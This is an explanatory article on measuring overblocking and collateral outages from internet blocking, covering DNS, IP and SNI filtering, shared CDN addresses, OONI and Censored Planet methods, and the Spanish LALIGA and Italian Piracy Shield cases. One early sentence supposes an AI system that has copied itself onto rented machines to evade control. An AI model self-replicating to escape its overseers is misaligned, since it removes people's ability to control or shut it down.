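# Measuring overblocking and collateral outages from network censorship and abuse blocking

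## How blocking one address or name cuts off others

Network blocking means deliberately stopping traffic to or from particular machines, names or services on the internet. Governments use it against content they have banned, courts order it against copyright infringement, and security teams use it daily against spam and attacks. Blocks act on identifiers, chiefly numeric addresses and domain names, and many unrelated parties often depend on the same one, so a block aimed at one party can cut off the others. In August 2022 an Austrian court ordered internet providers to block 11 addresses to stop 14 websites accused of copyright infringement. Thousands of other websites became unreachable in Austria over two days, according to *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022), an account by Cloudflare, the company whose addresses were blocked. Anyone considering a block, whether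 against a pirate site or against an AI system that has copied itself onto rented machines, needs some idea of what else it would cut off.

Overblocking means blocking sites, services or users that the block was not aimed at. A collateral outage is a period in which a service fails because of a block aimed at something else. The two overlap but are not the same. An untargeted website behind a blocked address counts as overblocked even if nobody tries to visit it. A shop whose address still works can suffer a collateral outage if its payment service is behind a blocked address. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) classes overblocking as a filter's false positives and uses "underblocking" for its false negatives, the targets it fails to block.

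### One web request, step by step

To open the page https://blog.example/recipes, a browser looks up the name blog.example, connects to the address it gets back, sends the site's name while setting up encryption, and then requests the page. *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) lists eight ways to stop such a request, at the user's device, at the server, in the network between them or in the naming system. Most blockers control only one or two of those places. An internet provider, for example, runs its own cables and usually a lookup server, but doesn't control the website.

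The domain name system (DNS) translates a domain name into IP addresses, the numbers the network uses to deliver traffic. The browser sends its query to a resolver, a lookup server that the user's internet provider usually runs. To block a site through DNS, the provider configures the resolver to refuse the query, to report that the name does not exist, or to return the address of a warning page. Other sites at the same IP address stay reachable, but everything under the blocked name may become unreachable, including email. Dornseif (2003), in *Government mandated blocking of foreign Web content*, traced much of this damage to the design of DNS software, which manages names in branches called zones. A provider that creates a false zone for one name must copy in all the genuine records it wants to preserve, but it often has no way to get the full list.

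Some censors instead rewrite DNS answers in transit, which can also affect users in other countries whose queries pass through the same equipment. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) describes an error in January 2014 in which China's filter directed all requests passing through it to a single domain.

Once the browser has the IP address, it starts sending packets there. A router can discard every packet bound for that address. Routers use the IP address and ignore the domain name, so the block cuts off every website at the address, along with other services there such as mail or chat. A rule that covers only the ports (numbered channels) used for web traffic can spare some of those services, but it still blocks every website. Blocking with false routing information can also disrupt access in other countries. In 2008, Pakistan Telecom changed its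 routes for YouTube to censor the site within Pakistan. The new routes spread to other networks, and Hall and colleagues recount that YouTube traffic from the entire internet went to Pakistan for many hours.

A server that hosts many sites needs the name of the one the visitor wants before it can present the right security certificate. The browser therefore includes the site's name in its first handshake message, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI), which is normally unencrypted. Filtering equipment can read this field and cut only the connections that name a listed site, so other sites at the same address stay reachable. But a badly written rule can still block too much, for example when a rule meant for a single subdomain covers a popular parent domain and everything under it.

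Newer protocols encrypt the domain name. A filter that cannot read the name must either allow or block all such connections. In 2020, China began blocking every connection that used an early version of this encryption, including innocuous ones.

On an unencrypted connection, a filter can read the full web address and block a single page. HTTPS encrypts web traffic, hiding the page's path and content, so a provider that wants to block blog.example/recipes generally has to block all of blog.example unless it can decrypt the traffic. On sites that host other people's work, this can block a large amount of unrelated material. China once dropped all traffic to GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, for three days over a single repository.

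Filtering by name seems more precise than filtering by address, but Barnes and colleagues note that narrower targeting tends to be more complex, less efficient or easier to evade. Cloudflare says providers, including large ones, keep using address blocking because it takes little effort and most network equipment already supports it.

### Who shares an address

Since the 1990s, web protocols have let one machine serve many sites with different names from one address, and hosting companies use this to sell shared hosting. A content delivery network (CDN) is a company that extends this practice by serving many customers' sites from a shared pool of addresses, usually through machines close to the visitors. Cloudflare is one of the largest CDNs.

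The newest figures on address sharing come from *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* (Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, 2026), which combined ten years of DNS records with its own lookups. Fewer than 0.2% of domains ending in .com, .net or .org had an IPv4 address (the older and still dominant kind) to themselves, compared with 9% of the million most popular domains. Fifty addresses served 55% of all domains with those three endings. One author works for Cloudflare, whose business is disrupted when IP addresses are blocked, but the DNS records come from a public repository.

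Those totals can overstate the harm from blocking, because some of the most crowded addresses hold mainly parked domains, which someone has registered but not put to use. Even excluding addresses that hold only parked domains, the top 50 addresses served 48% of domains. The number of domains per address also varies widely within a single company. Squarespace, a website builder, had about 9.8 million live domains on its busiest address and 3 on its median one. The average number of sites per address is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular block.

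Blocking a range of addresses can cut off many more services than blocking a single address. One rule can cover a whole subnet, which is a contiguous range of addresses. A common small subnet has 256 addresses, and a larger one can have 65,536. Blockers are most tempted to use such rules against targets that rent space from cloud companies, because a site there can move by taking a new address and changing one DNS record. The blocker must then either keep chasing the site or block the whole range from which the cloud company hands out addresses. Russia blocked on a very large scale in its 2018 action against the messaging service Telegram. Blocking a cloud subnet may cut off the machines behind a phone app or a company's internal systems as well as websites.

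Users share addresses as well. IPv4 allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries had exhausted their free pools by the early 2010s. Many providers responded with carrier-grade network address translation, which puts many households behind one address, just as a home router does for the devices in one household. Giotsas and Fayed put the number of users behind one such address at hundreds or even thousands in *One IP address, many users*, a 2025 article for Cloudflare. The subscribers did not choose this arrangement and generally do not know about it.

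### Blocking servers and blocking clients

When several sites or users share an address or name, the accidental victims of a block depend on which end of the connection it targets. Server blocking stops a network's users from reaching a destination, which also harms the other sites there and the users who wanted to reach them. In client blocking, a website, or a security company acting for it, refuses traffic from a source address, which also shuts out other people who share that address.

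Censorship restricts content or services that an authority objects to, while abuse blocking defends against spam, malware and attacks. Censors mostly block servers and abuse teams often block clients, although browser makers and providers also block servers that distribute malware. Researchers can study censorship by testing from inside the country whether a site loads, but to study client blocking they have to find out who uses a refused address, which outsiders can't see directly.

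Limited evidence suggests that shared client addresses are restricted more than their traffic warrants. Giotsas and Fayed used Cloudflare's logs to compare addresses they classified as carrier-grade NAT with other addresses. Automated traffic made up a median of 4.8% of requests from the shared addresses and 4.7% from the others, and the mean was lower for the shared addresses, at 7% against 13.1%. Yet Cloudflare's customers rate-limited the shared addresses three times as often as the others, probably because the combined requests of many ordinary users look like those of one very busy client.

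It is less clear who bears this risk. Giotsas and Fayed stress that addresses are scarce in developing regions, which were late to receive allocations. Habib and colleagues found that 5% of client addresses sent 55% of web requests worldwide, and 83% in Zimbabwe, but that a country's addresses per person, mobile use and dominance by a single provider all predicted such concentration poorly. They conclude that nobody can identify the most exposed users in advance. The two findings are partly compatible, because the number of users per address and the concentration of traffic on a few addresses are different quantities. Still, the second finding is a reason not to estimate client-side damage from national address counts.

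### Two ratios

Two ratios describe the precision of a block. Let *T* be the number of intended targets it blocks and *C* the number of other items it blocks along with them.

- Innocent share of everything blocked = *C* / (*C* + *T*)
- Innocent items lost per intended target = *C* / *T*

If a hypothetical address hosts 1 targeted site and 999 others, blocking it cuts off 999 innocent sites per target, and the innocent share of blocked sites is 999 / 1,000, or 99.9%. If the address hosted 9,999 others, the harm would be about ten times as great. The number of innocent sites lost per target would rise to 9,999, but the innocent share would rise only to 99.99%.

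The European Information Society Institute, a Slovak nonprofit, reviewed Russia's blocking regime for a case before the European Court of Human Rights. By its count, which Cloudflare quotes, Russia had blocked 6,522,629 internet resources as of June 28, 2017, of which 6,335,850, or 97%, were collateral. If the remaining 186,779 were all intended targets, about 34 resources were collateral for each target. The invented address had a similar collateral share, 99.9%, but almost 30 times as many losses per target. The share helps show whether a block is indiscriminate, but the loss per target is more useful for comparing methods or forecasting the harm of a longer blocklist.

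Neither ratio means much without a defined unit. If 900 of the 999 neighbours are parked domains, the loss per target falls to 99 working sites. A count of sites also gives a hospital's booking page the same weight as an abandoned blog, and does not measure how many people tried to reach either. If the target later moves elsewhere while the block stays in place, the innocent share rises to 100%, and the block cuts off the 999 neighbours with no benefit.

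### Why there is seldom a true list

Calculating either ratio exactly requires knowing what the authority meant to block, what each network actually blocked, and what else depended on the blocked identifiers, and all three are usually uncertain.

Many blocking orders are not public. *DNS at Risk* (2025), a report by i2Coalition, an internet industry group with a stake in the matter, says that authorities often impose blocks without transparency or accountability. The Austrian court gave Cloudflare no notice, and the company pieced together what happened from customer complaints and press reports. Austria does publish its active blocks, but knowing a blocked address is not enough to identify every site behind it. DNS maps names to addresses but has no complete index in the other direction. The answers also vary by place and over time, so a full list would require looking up every existing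 name from everywhere, continuously.

Even a public order can leave its target vague, and providers then carry it out in different ways. In February 2002 the district government of Düsseldorf, Germany, ordered 78 providers to block two far-right websites hosted in the United States. Dornseif could not obtain the list of these providers, so the May 2003 survey used a sample of resolvers found through web directories and guesswork, and is not representative. All 27 providers in the tally interfered with the "www" form of one site's name, but twelve left the same site open under the name without "www". Fifteen also cut off a subdomain that was run by other people and not mentioned in the order. All 27 disrupted at least some email, although the order concerned only the web.

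How many of the 27 complied with the order depends on how it is interpreted, because its wording varied between pages, sites and whole offerings. Fifteen complied if it covered all communication with every name in the domain, but none did if it covered only web access, as its wording suggests. The number of innocent items counted as blocked therefore also depends on the interpretation.

Finally, a block often looks like an ordinary fault. Some censors show a notice, but others act covertly, as Wendzel and colleagues put it, and leave the user with a misleading error. A router that silently discards packets produces the same timeout as a crashed server, and the website's operator may notice nothing until visitors complain. A site that is down for maintenance can also look censored. Measurement projects such as OONI and Censored Planet therefore use control measurements, which repeat the test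 from a network believed to be unblocked to see whether the site fails there too.

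## Finding out which addresses and names are blocked

Where no authority publishes its blocks, researchers have to infer them from failed connections. Some run tests on volunteers' devices inside the network they are studying. Others send traffic into that network from outside and look for signs of interference in the replies. Tests from inside can detect a blocked IP address directly. Most tests from outside detect only the filtering of names, so they miss blocked addresses, which cause much of the overblocking.

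### Tests on volunteers' devices

The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a nonprofit founded in 2012, collects results from volunteers who install its app, OONI Probe. The public collection holds more than 3 billion measurements from 30,000 networks, according to OONI's 2026 report *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*.

The app's main website test, Web Connectivity, performs the steps of an ordinary web request and records each result. After the DNS lookup, it tries to open a connection with TCP, a protocol that begins with an exchange of three short packets. For an HTTPS site, it then sets up encryption with the TLS protocol. Finally, it requests the page over HTTP.

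As a control, a server that OONI runs elsewhere tests the same site. OONI's *Web Connectivity* describes how the test compares the two results. If the DNS answers differ, the test reports possible DNS blocking. If the volunteer's device cannot open a TCP connection, the test reports possible IP blocking. Signs of possible HTTP blocking are a failed page request, a different status code, or a page that differs from the control in length, header names and title all at once. OONI calls these results "anomalies" because a mismatch can have causes other than blocking.

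In the original test, if the resolver gave a false address, the app connected to the wrong machine and never tested the right one. OONI's *webconnectivity* (2022) documents a rewritten version that queries several resolvers and tries every address it gets, including any that only the control server found. One run can now show that a provider falsifies the DNS answer but doesn't block the real address.

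Researchers have drawn wrong conclusions by missing this distinction. *Advancing the Art of Censorship Data Analysis* (Sundara Raman, Virkud and colleagues, 2023) re-examined a study of Myanmar in 2021 and found that providers applied DNS and IP blocking at the same time. The earlier study had concluded that they used DNS blocking in some cases and IP blocking in others. Some volunteers had used public resolvers such as Google's, which avoided the DNS block, so they encountered the IP block instead.

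### Tests from outside

Censored Planet, a project at the University of Michigan, measures blocking without volunteers. It sends requests to thousands of machines already open to the public internet, such as resolvers and web servers, and infers blocking from their replies. It tests about 2,000 websites on a regular schedule. Three of its tools cover different kinds of block.

Satellite tests DNS by querying resolvers in many countries for a site's addresses and comparing the answers with those from trusted resolvers. It then connects to each returned address and collects the server's certificate, because a server hosting a censor's warning page can rarely present a valid one for the blocked site. A correct DNS answer does not show that users can reach the address, and the resolvers Satellite can query from outside may not be the ones that home subscribers use.

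Hyperquack tests for filtering by name. It first sends a web server in the country a request for a harmless site that the server does not host, and records the error page that the server normally returns. It then repeats the request with a name that a censor might block. If the connection breaks off, times out or returns a warning page, filtering equipment along the route has probably reacted to the name. A variant uses echo servers, which send back whatever they receive, so any change in the reply suggests interference.

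Hyperquack cannot detect a block on a website's IP address, because its packets go to the test server and never to the website. It also misses filters that act only on connections users open from inside the country.

Augur fills part of that gap by testing whether two distant machines can exchange packets, without controlling either. It builds on a technique of Ensafi and colleagues that Wendzel and colleagues describe. Some machines number all the packets they send with a single counter, the IP-ID. The researcher picks one such machine in the country under study and proceeds as follows:

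1. Send the machine an unexpected packet and read the counter from its reply.
2. Send the website a connection request that carries the machine's address as a forged sender.
3. The website answers the machine, which never asked for a connection and so sends a rejection. The counter rises by 1.
4. Probe the machine again. Its reply raises the counter by another 1.

A total rise of 2 means packets passed in both directions. A rise of 1 means the website's answer never reached the machine, but it doesn't show whether packets in the other direction are blocked too. If the answer arrives but the machine's rejection cannot get back, the website sends its answer again, the machine rejects it again, and the counter rises further, to 4 in Wendzel and colleagues' example.

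The technique works only if the machine keeps a single counter and the website has an open port. Other traffic from the machine also moves the counter, so one reading is weak evidence. The technique cannot detect filtering by name because the forged request contains no site name.

### The rule OONI used in Spain

A volunteer's failed connection doesn't prove that an address is blocked, so researchers need a rule for when to count it as blocked. OONI's work on Spain is a useful example because the blocks were short. In December 2024 a Barcelona court instructed Spanish internet providers to block addresses associated with pirate streams of LALIGA, the top men's football league. Since February 2025 providers have blocked addresses during matches.

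OONI analysed tests from January 1 to June 1, 2026, with a control in Frankfurt, Germany. For each IP address, it counted successful and failed TCP connections from each Spanish network in each hour. It treated the address as blocked on that network in that hour if both of these conditions held:

- The address had more than five control measurements, and under 1% of them failed.
- The network made at least two tests of the address within the hour, and over 90% of them failed.

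These percentages are stricter than they look when there are few tests. If a network made ten or fewer tests in the hour, a single success meant the address was not counted as blocked. One failure among 100 or fewer control measurements also excluded it. The rule therefore misses some real blocks. For example, if a provider starts blocking at 8:45, successful tests from earlier in that hour will usually hide the block.

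The minimum numbers of tests are less demanding. Six successful control measurements do not show that an address is reliable, because an address that fails 10% of the time would still pass six in a row about 53% of the time. Two failures within an hour may also come from the same device, seconds apart.

OONI also had a way to identify interference without repeated failures. On one network, Digi Mobil, volunteers received a forged certificate with the name core1.netops.test instead of the website's own certificate. An ordinary fault would not produce that certificate, so OONI counted a single sighting as proof. Of the 7,441 addresses it found blocked by either method, 7,334 had shown the forged certificate. Only the hourly rule identified the other 107, but on OONI's figures nearly all the affected domains were behind those addresses, so the headline estimate of the damage depends heavily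 on that rule.

Cloudflare, whose customers accounted for most of the affected domains, sponsored part of the work. OONI says it conducted the research independently and has published its data and analysis.

### How many false alarms to expect

The rule could flag addresses that are not blocked. Suppose that connections to a working, unblocked address fail 1% of the time, independently of one another. If a network tests the address twice in an hour, the chance that both tests fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If the data cover 100 such addresses for 1,200 hours each, or 120,000 address-hours, the rule would produce about 12 false alarms.

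Real failures tend to come together, because whatever broke the first connection is often still there for the second. Let *N* be the number of address-hours, *p* the chance that the first test fails, and *r* the chance that the second fails if the first did. Then:

Expected false alarms = *N* × *p* × *r*

If failures are independent, *r* equals *p*. Otherwise it can be far higher:

| Chance that the second test fails if the first did | Expected false alarms in 120,000 address-hours |
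|---|---|
| 1% (independent failures) | 12 |
| 10% | 120 |
| 50% | 600 |
| 100% | 1,200 |

Suppose the same data contained 1,200 address-hours of real blocking, all correctly identified. About 1% of the address-hours reported as blocked would be false positives if failures were independent, and a third would be if *r* were 50%. Nobody has published a value of *r* for the Spanish data, so none of these figures is an estimate of OONI's actual error rate.

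Correlation also makes the number of false alarms less predictable. Twelve independent false alarms would be scattered across addresses and weeks, while correlated ones might not appear for a month and then affect a hundred addresses in one evening. A false alarm on an address shared by many domains is especially serious because it can add hundreds of thousands of domains to the estimated damage.

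Failures can be correlated for several reasons:

- **The volunteer's own connection.** The Frankfurt control shows that a website is working, but not that a volunteer's Wi-Fi is. As OONI's *Ontology* warns, 42 measurements may be one device measuring 42 times.
- **An outage across a network or country.** When Belarus shut down much of its internet on August 9, 2020, the number of Censored Planet tests failing at the TCP stage rose about a hundredfold. Those failures could have passed for website blocking, but Sundara Raman and colleagues found that failed control measurements, sent to the same machines, had also risen about tenfold.
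- **A fault at the website.** In 2017 a Brazilian news site, pernambuco.com, was reportedly inaccessible on many networks. Xynou (2017), in *New study*, reported that the cause was a DNS misconfiguration.
- **A fault in the testing software.** The messaging app Signal replaced the root certificate that its software trusts, and older versions of OONI Probe then reported Signal's valid certificates as invalid. The control server did not have the fault, so the difference looked like blocking.

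Running more tests at once helps little against these problems, because a third test during the same outage will probably fail too. Wendzel and colleagues cite advice from Bhaskar and Pearce to repeat tests at intervals of about 30 minutes. Counting separate devices instead of measurements also helps, and is possible with OONI's newer data, which include an anonymous identifier for each device.

The best evidence that the Spanish failures came from blocking rather than ordinary outages is their timing. OONI followed one frequently tested address, 188.114.97.5, and found that on seven networks connections began to fail shortly before football matches and recovered soon after. This pattern is much stronger evidence for the overall finding than for the blocking of any one listed address in a given hour.

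The same failure on many networks at once is weaker evidence of blocking when there is no such schedule, because a change at a CDN or a faulty release of the testing app can also cause it. OONI's *User guide* therefore advises checking whether the site also started failing in other countries.

### Differences that are not blocks

CDNs cause many false positives because they often direct users in different places to different addresses. When OONI's current software finds that a DNS answer matches nothing in the control, it gives the result a "blocked" score of 0.75 out of 1. It gives the same score when it has nothing to compare because the control server did not look up that site during the hour. OONI's *Implementation plan* lists this rule as the main suspected cause of false positives.

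Censored Planet had a similar problem with Akamai, a large CDN. If a Hyperquack request goes to an Akamai server and names a site that Akamai also hosts, the server doesn't return the usual error page. Earlier studies had often counted these responses as censorship. Sundara Raman and colleagues found nearly 62 million of them between January and September 2022, or 3.3% of Hyperquack's HTTP measurements. All other unexpected responses and failed requests came to about 2.25%, and only 0.04% matched a known blocking page.

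Ignoring every answer that points to a large company's servers would mean missing some real blocking, because China's filter sometimes gives addresses belonging to Facebook or Twitter as false answers. Checking whether the server has a valid certificate for the requested site is a better test. Wendzel and colleagues report that Tsai and colleagues found no blocking page with a valid certificate for the site it replaced.

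Sometimes the website itself blocks the visitor. On April 11, 2021, Censored Planet looked up 75 US government and military domains. The lookups returned the correct address 98.35% of the time in the United States and 36.06% of the time in China. But 19.06% of the lookups in China failed with an error that earlier research had traced to the domains' own name servers, which were refusing queries from China. Those failures should not be counted as Chinese censorship.

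Researchers can mistake company firewalls for national policy in the same way. *Mind the IP Gap* (Martiny, Bin Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) found signs of DNS censorship in 0.9% of its US tests. These results came from corporate networks, which made up more than half of the study's US vantage points.

Location data can also be wrong. A volunteer in one country who uses a virtual private network may appear to be in another. According to *Faulty Measurement Detection and Anonymous Credentials at OONI* (2026), a small amount of this noise distorts results most where there are few genuine volunteers, as in much of the Asia-Pacific region. Even a correct location may not identify the censor, because traffic can pass through a third country.

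### Blocks that the tests miss

OONI and Censored Planet rely mainly on lists of websites compiled by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, with the help of regional experts. The lists favour sites that a censor might want to block, but overblocking can affect any site. Because sites share addresses, a test of one listed site can still reveal a block that affects thousands of unlisted ones. If no listed site uses a blocked address, though, the tests will miss that block.

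The lists also make blocking easier to detect at addresses that host many listed sites. Suppose each listed site has a 5% chance of being tested on a given network in a given hour, and no site is tested twice. An address with 40 listed sites would then have about a 60% chance of reaching the two tests that the Spanish rule requires, while an address with one listed site could never reach two. OONI acknowledges this bias, which leads it to undercount blocked addresses at companies such as Amazon that spread their customers across many addresses. The bias largely did not affect detection of the forged certificate on Digi Mobil, since one test was enough.

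Coverage also depends on where volunteers live and when they run the app. OONI limited its Spanish findings to the networks with the most data, and warned that an hour without observed blocking means little if there were few tests. It doesn't set a fixed number of measurements as enough, but says volunteers would ideally test every listed site at least once a day for years, on as many of a country's networks as possible.

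Another gap is that most censorship research has tested only IPv4, although over a third of Google's users now have direct access to IPv6, the newer address system. Martiny and colleagues sent 22.4 million DNS queries for 714 domains to resolvers that supported both systems. In Thailand, they found on average 80% less DNS censorship over IPv6 than over IPv4.

In *ProtoScan*, Wampler, Bin Tanveer and colleagues (2025) used a different method that also covered web filtering. They sent requests for sensitive sites to unused addresses in 186 countries, so any reply had to come from filtering equipment. In Tanzania and Turkey, they detected filtering only over IPv4. Their method cannot detect IP blocking, and they chose the addresses from October 2022 routing data, so the results may be out of date.

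Testing only IPv4 can overstate or understate overblocking. If a provider blocks only a site's IPv4 address, users with IPv6 may still reach the site, and the test will overstate the damage. If the provider also blocks IPv6 addresses, the test will miss some of the sites cut off.

### Checking OONI's anomalies from outside

Tests from inside and outside have different weaknesses, so agreement between them should be more reliable than either alone. In *The WorldWideBlock Toolkit* (2026), Riedler, Ververis and Bajpai used their own remote measurements to check six months of OONI data, from September 2024 to February 2025. The abstract gives totals of over 20 million anomalies and more than 500 million remote measurements. But the results section describes the 20,496,415 OONI records as measurements, which produced "numerous anomalies", and its totals for the remote tests add up to about 493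 million.

To check 7.5 million DNS anomalies, the researchers tried to requery the resolvers that had given OONI's volunteers suspicious answers. They could reach only 1,112 of the 32,217 resolvers. For most of the others, they had to reuse the answers OONI had recorded, which provides no independent confirmation.

Of 41,508 pairs of a domain and a reachable resolver, only 5,381 (13%) still looked censored in the second test. The other 87% isn't a reliable estimate of how many of OONI's DNS anomalies are false, because some blocks may have ended before that test, and resolvers that answer queries from anyone are probably not typical of those that serve home users. Still, the result shows that a raw DNS anomaly is weak evidence of blocking.

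To test for filtering by name, the researchers used a method like Hyperquack's, with servers that Censored Planet had identified. They looked for servers in the same autonomous system (AS) as the volunteer. An AS is a network under one operator's routing policy, such as an internet provider's network. They kept a domain on their list if OONI's test and the remote test both showed it was blocked in the same AS. They also tested a combined list of domains from one server in each AS, so many of the 486 million name-filtering tests were not retests of a particular anomaly. About 2.76 million tests (0.6%) indicated censorship.

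The quality of those results depended on the type of server. Of the apparent blocking pages returned by echo servers, 95% matched a known pattern, compared with 58% for ordinary web servers, partly because some web servers gave inconsistent replies and others were behind a company's own firewall. Tests using servers in Kyrgyzstan also produced Russia's national blocking page for 3,695 domains, probably because some of Kyrgyzstan's traffic passes through Russia.

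The combined list gave a more plausible picture of censorship than the raw data. In the raw data, France and Brazil were among the three countries with the most anomalies. After the checks, Iran, China and Russia were at the top and France fell to 13th. The United States was still in the top ten, which Riedler and colleagues took as a sign of remaining false positives. They judged the ranking partly by Freedom House's internet freedom ratings, which are a reasonable check at the country level but cannot confirm that a particular domain was blocked.

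This validation is of little use for IP blocking. Like Hyperquack, the remote tests for name filtering never contacted the website's own address. If a provider blocked only that address, OONI's test would fail, the remote test would succeed, and the comparison would leave out a real block. The study therefore neither confirms nor undermines the results of the hourly rule in Spain.

OONI has no measured error rate for its current software either. Its staff set the scores by hand, so a "blocked" score of 0.9 means the person who wrote the rule considered the evidence strong, not that 90% of such cases are real blocks. To measure the error rate, OONI is building a collection of results that people label without first seeing how the software classified them. Two people have contributed labels so far, and the collection is far below its target size.

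## Counting the sites behind a blocked address

A list of blocked addresses doesn't show which sites became unreachable, so researchers build an index from addresses to domain names. They look up millions of names, record the addresses returned, and reverse the records to find every name that shares a blocked address. The count depends heavily on which names and addresses they include, and on whether they check what is at each name.

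### From addresses to names

OONI's 2026 study of Spain is a good example of the procedure. Having identified the blocked addresses on each network hour by hour, OONI counted the domains behind them in four steps:

1. **Compile a list of domains.** OONI merged three rankings of a million sites each with Citizen Lab's test lists and names from certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the security certificates issued to websites. The merged list had 9.2 million names.
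2. **Look up every name repeatedly.** OONI did this four times a day from a machine in Spain and from another outside the country.
3. **Reverse the results.** Each address then has a list of the domains that resolved to it.
4. **Match the map to the blocks.** For each hour, OONI took the addresses it had found blocked and used the scan closest in time to find the domains behind them.

The location and timing of the lookups matter because a CDN can give different users different addresses. For this reason, *Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* (2025), a study of a worldwide network of small measurement devices, could not match even 50 domains one-to-one with addresses. OONI's scans began on May 4, 2026, so it used its earliest scan for blocks in the four months before that date.

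The last step also labels each domain. Let *A* be the set of addresses a domain resolved to in the nearest scan, and *B* the set of addresses found blocked on a network in that hour.

- Fully blocked: every address in *A* is also in *B*.
- Partially blocked: at least one address in *A* is in *B*, and at least one is not.

Suppose a provider blocks 192.0.2.1 and 192.0.2.2 in order to stop stream.example:

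| Domain | Addresses in the scan | Label |
|---|---|---|
| stream.example (the target) | 192.0.2.1 | Fully blocked |
| bakery.example | 192.0.2.1 | Fully blocked |
| school.example | 192.0.2.1 and 192.0.2.2 | Fully blocked |
| museum.example | 192.0.2.2 and 192.0.2.9 | Partially blocked |
| clinic.example | 192.0.2.9 | Not affected |

The block affects four domains, three of them innocent. Adding up the domains behind each blocked address would give five, because that counts school.example twice. Visitors may still reach museum.example, since browsers usually try another address when one fails. But without a test of 192.0.2.9, museum.example would get the "partially blocked" label even if the provider had blocked that address too.

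### Half a million domains in Spain

Between January and June 2026, OONI found 7,441 blocked addresses and 554,507 affected domains. A domain counted as affected if one provider blocked one of its addresses for one hour, so the total does not measure how long sites were down or how much of the country lost access to them.

In the worst hour on Telefónica's network, the blocks affected 478,052 domains, 86% of the total for the whole period. Telefónica had 144 hours with more than 400,000 affected domains, or at least 57.6 million domain-hours. Orange had 103 such hours, and OONI classed 92 of them as full blocks. In such hours OONI typically observed 4 to 20 blocked addresses, and 2 to 6 on Vodafone's main network. Most of the damage therefore came from a few addresses that providers blocked repeatedly.

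Blocking varied by provider. Mas Orange blocked little until late March, then regularly cut off more than 400,000 domains during matches. In February, its customers would have had quite different experiences from Telefónica's customers. Camiña (2026), in *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?*, reported for the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE that the blocks resumed with the new season.

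The damage was also very uneven across hosting companies. Cloudflare's main network had 90.4% of the affected domains on 30% of the blocked addresses. Amazon's main network had 2.1% of the domains on 58% of the addresses. Each company has a second network in OONI's data, and adding it widens the contrast:

| Company | Affected domains | Share of domains | Blocked addresses | Share of addresses | Domains per address |
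|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 519,326 | 93.7% | 2,220 | 30.0% | 234 |
| Squarespace | 18,592 | 3.4% | 1 | Under 0.1% | 18,592 |
| Amazon | 11,649 | 2.1% | 5,097 | 69.0% | 2.3 |
| All others | 4,943 | 0.9% | 70 | 0.9% | 71 |

OONI attributes the difference to how the companies use addresses. Cloudflare and Squarespace put many customers behind each address, while Amazon mainly rents out computing resources and gives customers their own addresses.

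The number of domains per address again varied widely. The 7,334 addresses that OONI identified from Digi Mobil's forged certificate hosted only 10,759 domains. The other 107 addresses must therefore account for at least 543,748 domains, or 98% of the total, an average of about 5,100 each. Outside Digi, blocking as few as four addresses affected more than 400,000 domains.

A company's share also depends on what researchers count. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) matched about 1.4 million DNS address records to the networks that owned the addresses, and found that 40.0% pointed to Cloudflare and 16.9% to Amazon. It counted records instead of domains, so a site with four addresses counted four times. Those shares aren't directly comparable with OONI's, but they suggest that the Spanish damage was far more concentrated on Cloudflare than you would expect from the company's size alone. Part of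 the gap may come from OONI's detection rule, which finds blocks more easily at addresses shared by many sites.

### Why 5.8% should be 6.0%

OONI reports that the 554,507 affected domains were 5.8% of the 9.2 million it tested, but 554,507 is 6.0% of 9.2 million. The published percentage would fit a list of about 9.5 to 9.6 million names. OONI does not explain the difference.

Other small mismatches suggest that the study's figures come from more than one version of the data. The percentages for blocked addresses use a base of 7,388, not 7,441, and the hours listed for Orange run to June 9, although the stated study period ends on June 1. A longer or later domain list could explain the 5.8%, but OONI reports nothing that confirms this. The key findings also give a different total of 554,510 domains, but that is the sum of the figures for each network, so three domains probably appear under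 two networks. None of these differences changes the scale of the result.

Describing the 9.2 million names as the internet's "most popular domains" is a more serious problem. Three rankings of a million sites can supply at most 3 million names, and Citizen Lab's lists are far shorter. Roughly two thirds of the names must therefore come from the certificate logs, which include obscure sites as well as popular ones. The result is the share of OONI's list that is affected, and the share of popular sites affected could be higher or lower.

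### Italy: a leaked blocklist

Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, runs Piracy Shield, a platform through which copyright holders submit addresses and domain names that providers must block within 30 minutes. AGCOM does not publish the list, so *90th Minute* (2025), by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, used a copy leaked on GitHub.

The leaked page described its contents as random data, so the researchers checked them. AGCOM's website lets anyone look up one address at a time, and an Italian internet provider, Infotech, runs a similar site. The researchers checked 7,624 addresses by hand on AGCOM's site, found that Infotech's site gave the same results, and used it to check the rest. They confirmed 10,918 addresses, of which 10,766 were still blocked on June 4, 2025. Those 10,766 made up over 99% of the addresses that Infotech reported as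 actively blocked that day.

The Twente team had a list of what was blocked, but it ran all its measurements from outside Italy to comply with Italian law and so did not observe the blocks. Its counts therefore assume that Italian providers carried out every block. OONI's counts for Spain do not need that assumption because they are based on failed connections that it observed. However, OONI had no list of what providers had blocked, so its counts miss any address that volunteers did not test.

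To map addresses to domains, the Italian study used OpenINTEL, which looks up a large part of the world's registered domains every day and supplied about 262 million names. The researchers added a single scan of about 1.8 billion names from certificate logs, including many subdomains that OpenINTEL does not cover. They also looked for blocked mail servers and name servers, the machines that answer DNS queries about a domain.

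They then tried to separate innocent sites from targets, which OONI had not done for its total. They first removed every name that Piracy Shield had itself blocked at any time. That left 7,114 names, 6,712 of them completely affected and 402 partially. Only 1,931 answered a web request. The researchers opened those pages and sorted them by hand:

- 510 had nothing to do with streaming.
- 617 were streaming sites.
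- 804 were impossible to classify, for example because the domain was parked or the page refused access.

Of the sites the team could classify, 45% were innocent. The number of innocent sites among the 1,931 is between 510 and 1,314, depending on how many of the 804 unclear cases were innocent. APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, nonetheless describes all 7,114 names as "collateral damage", including the 617 streaming sites.

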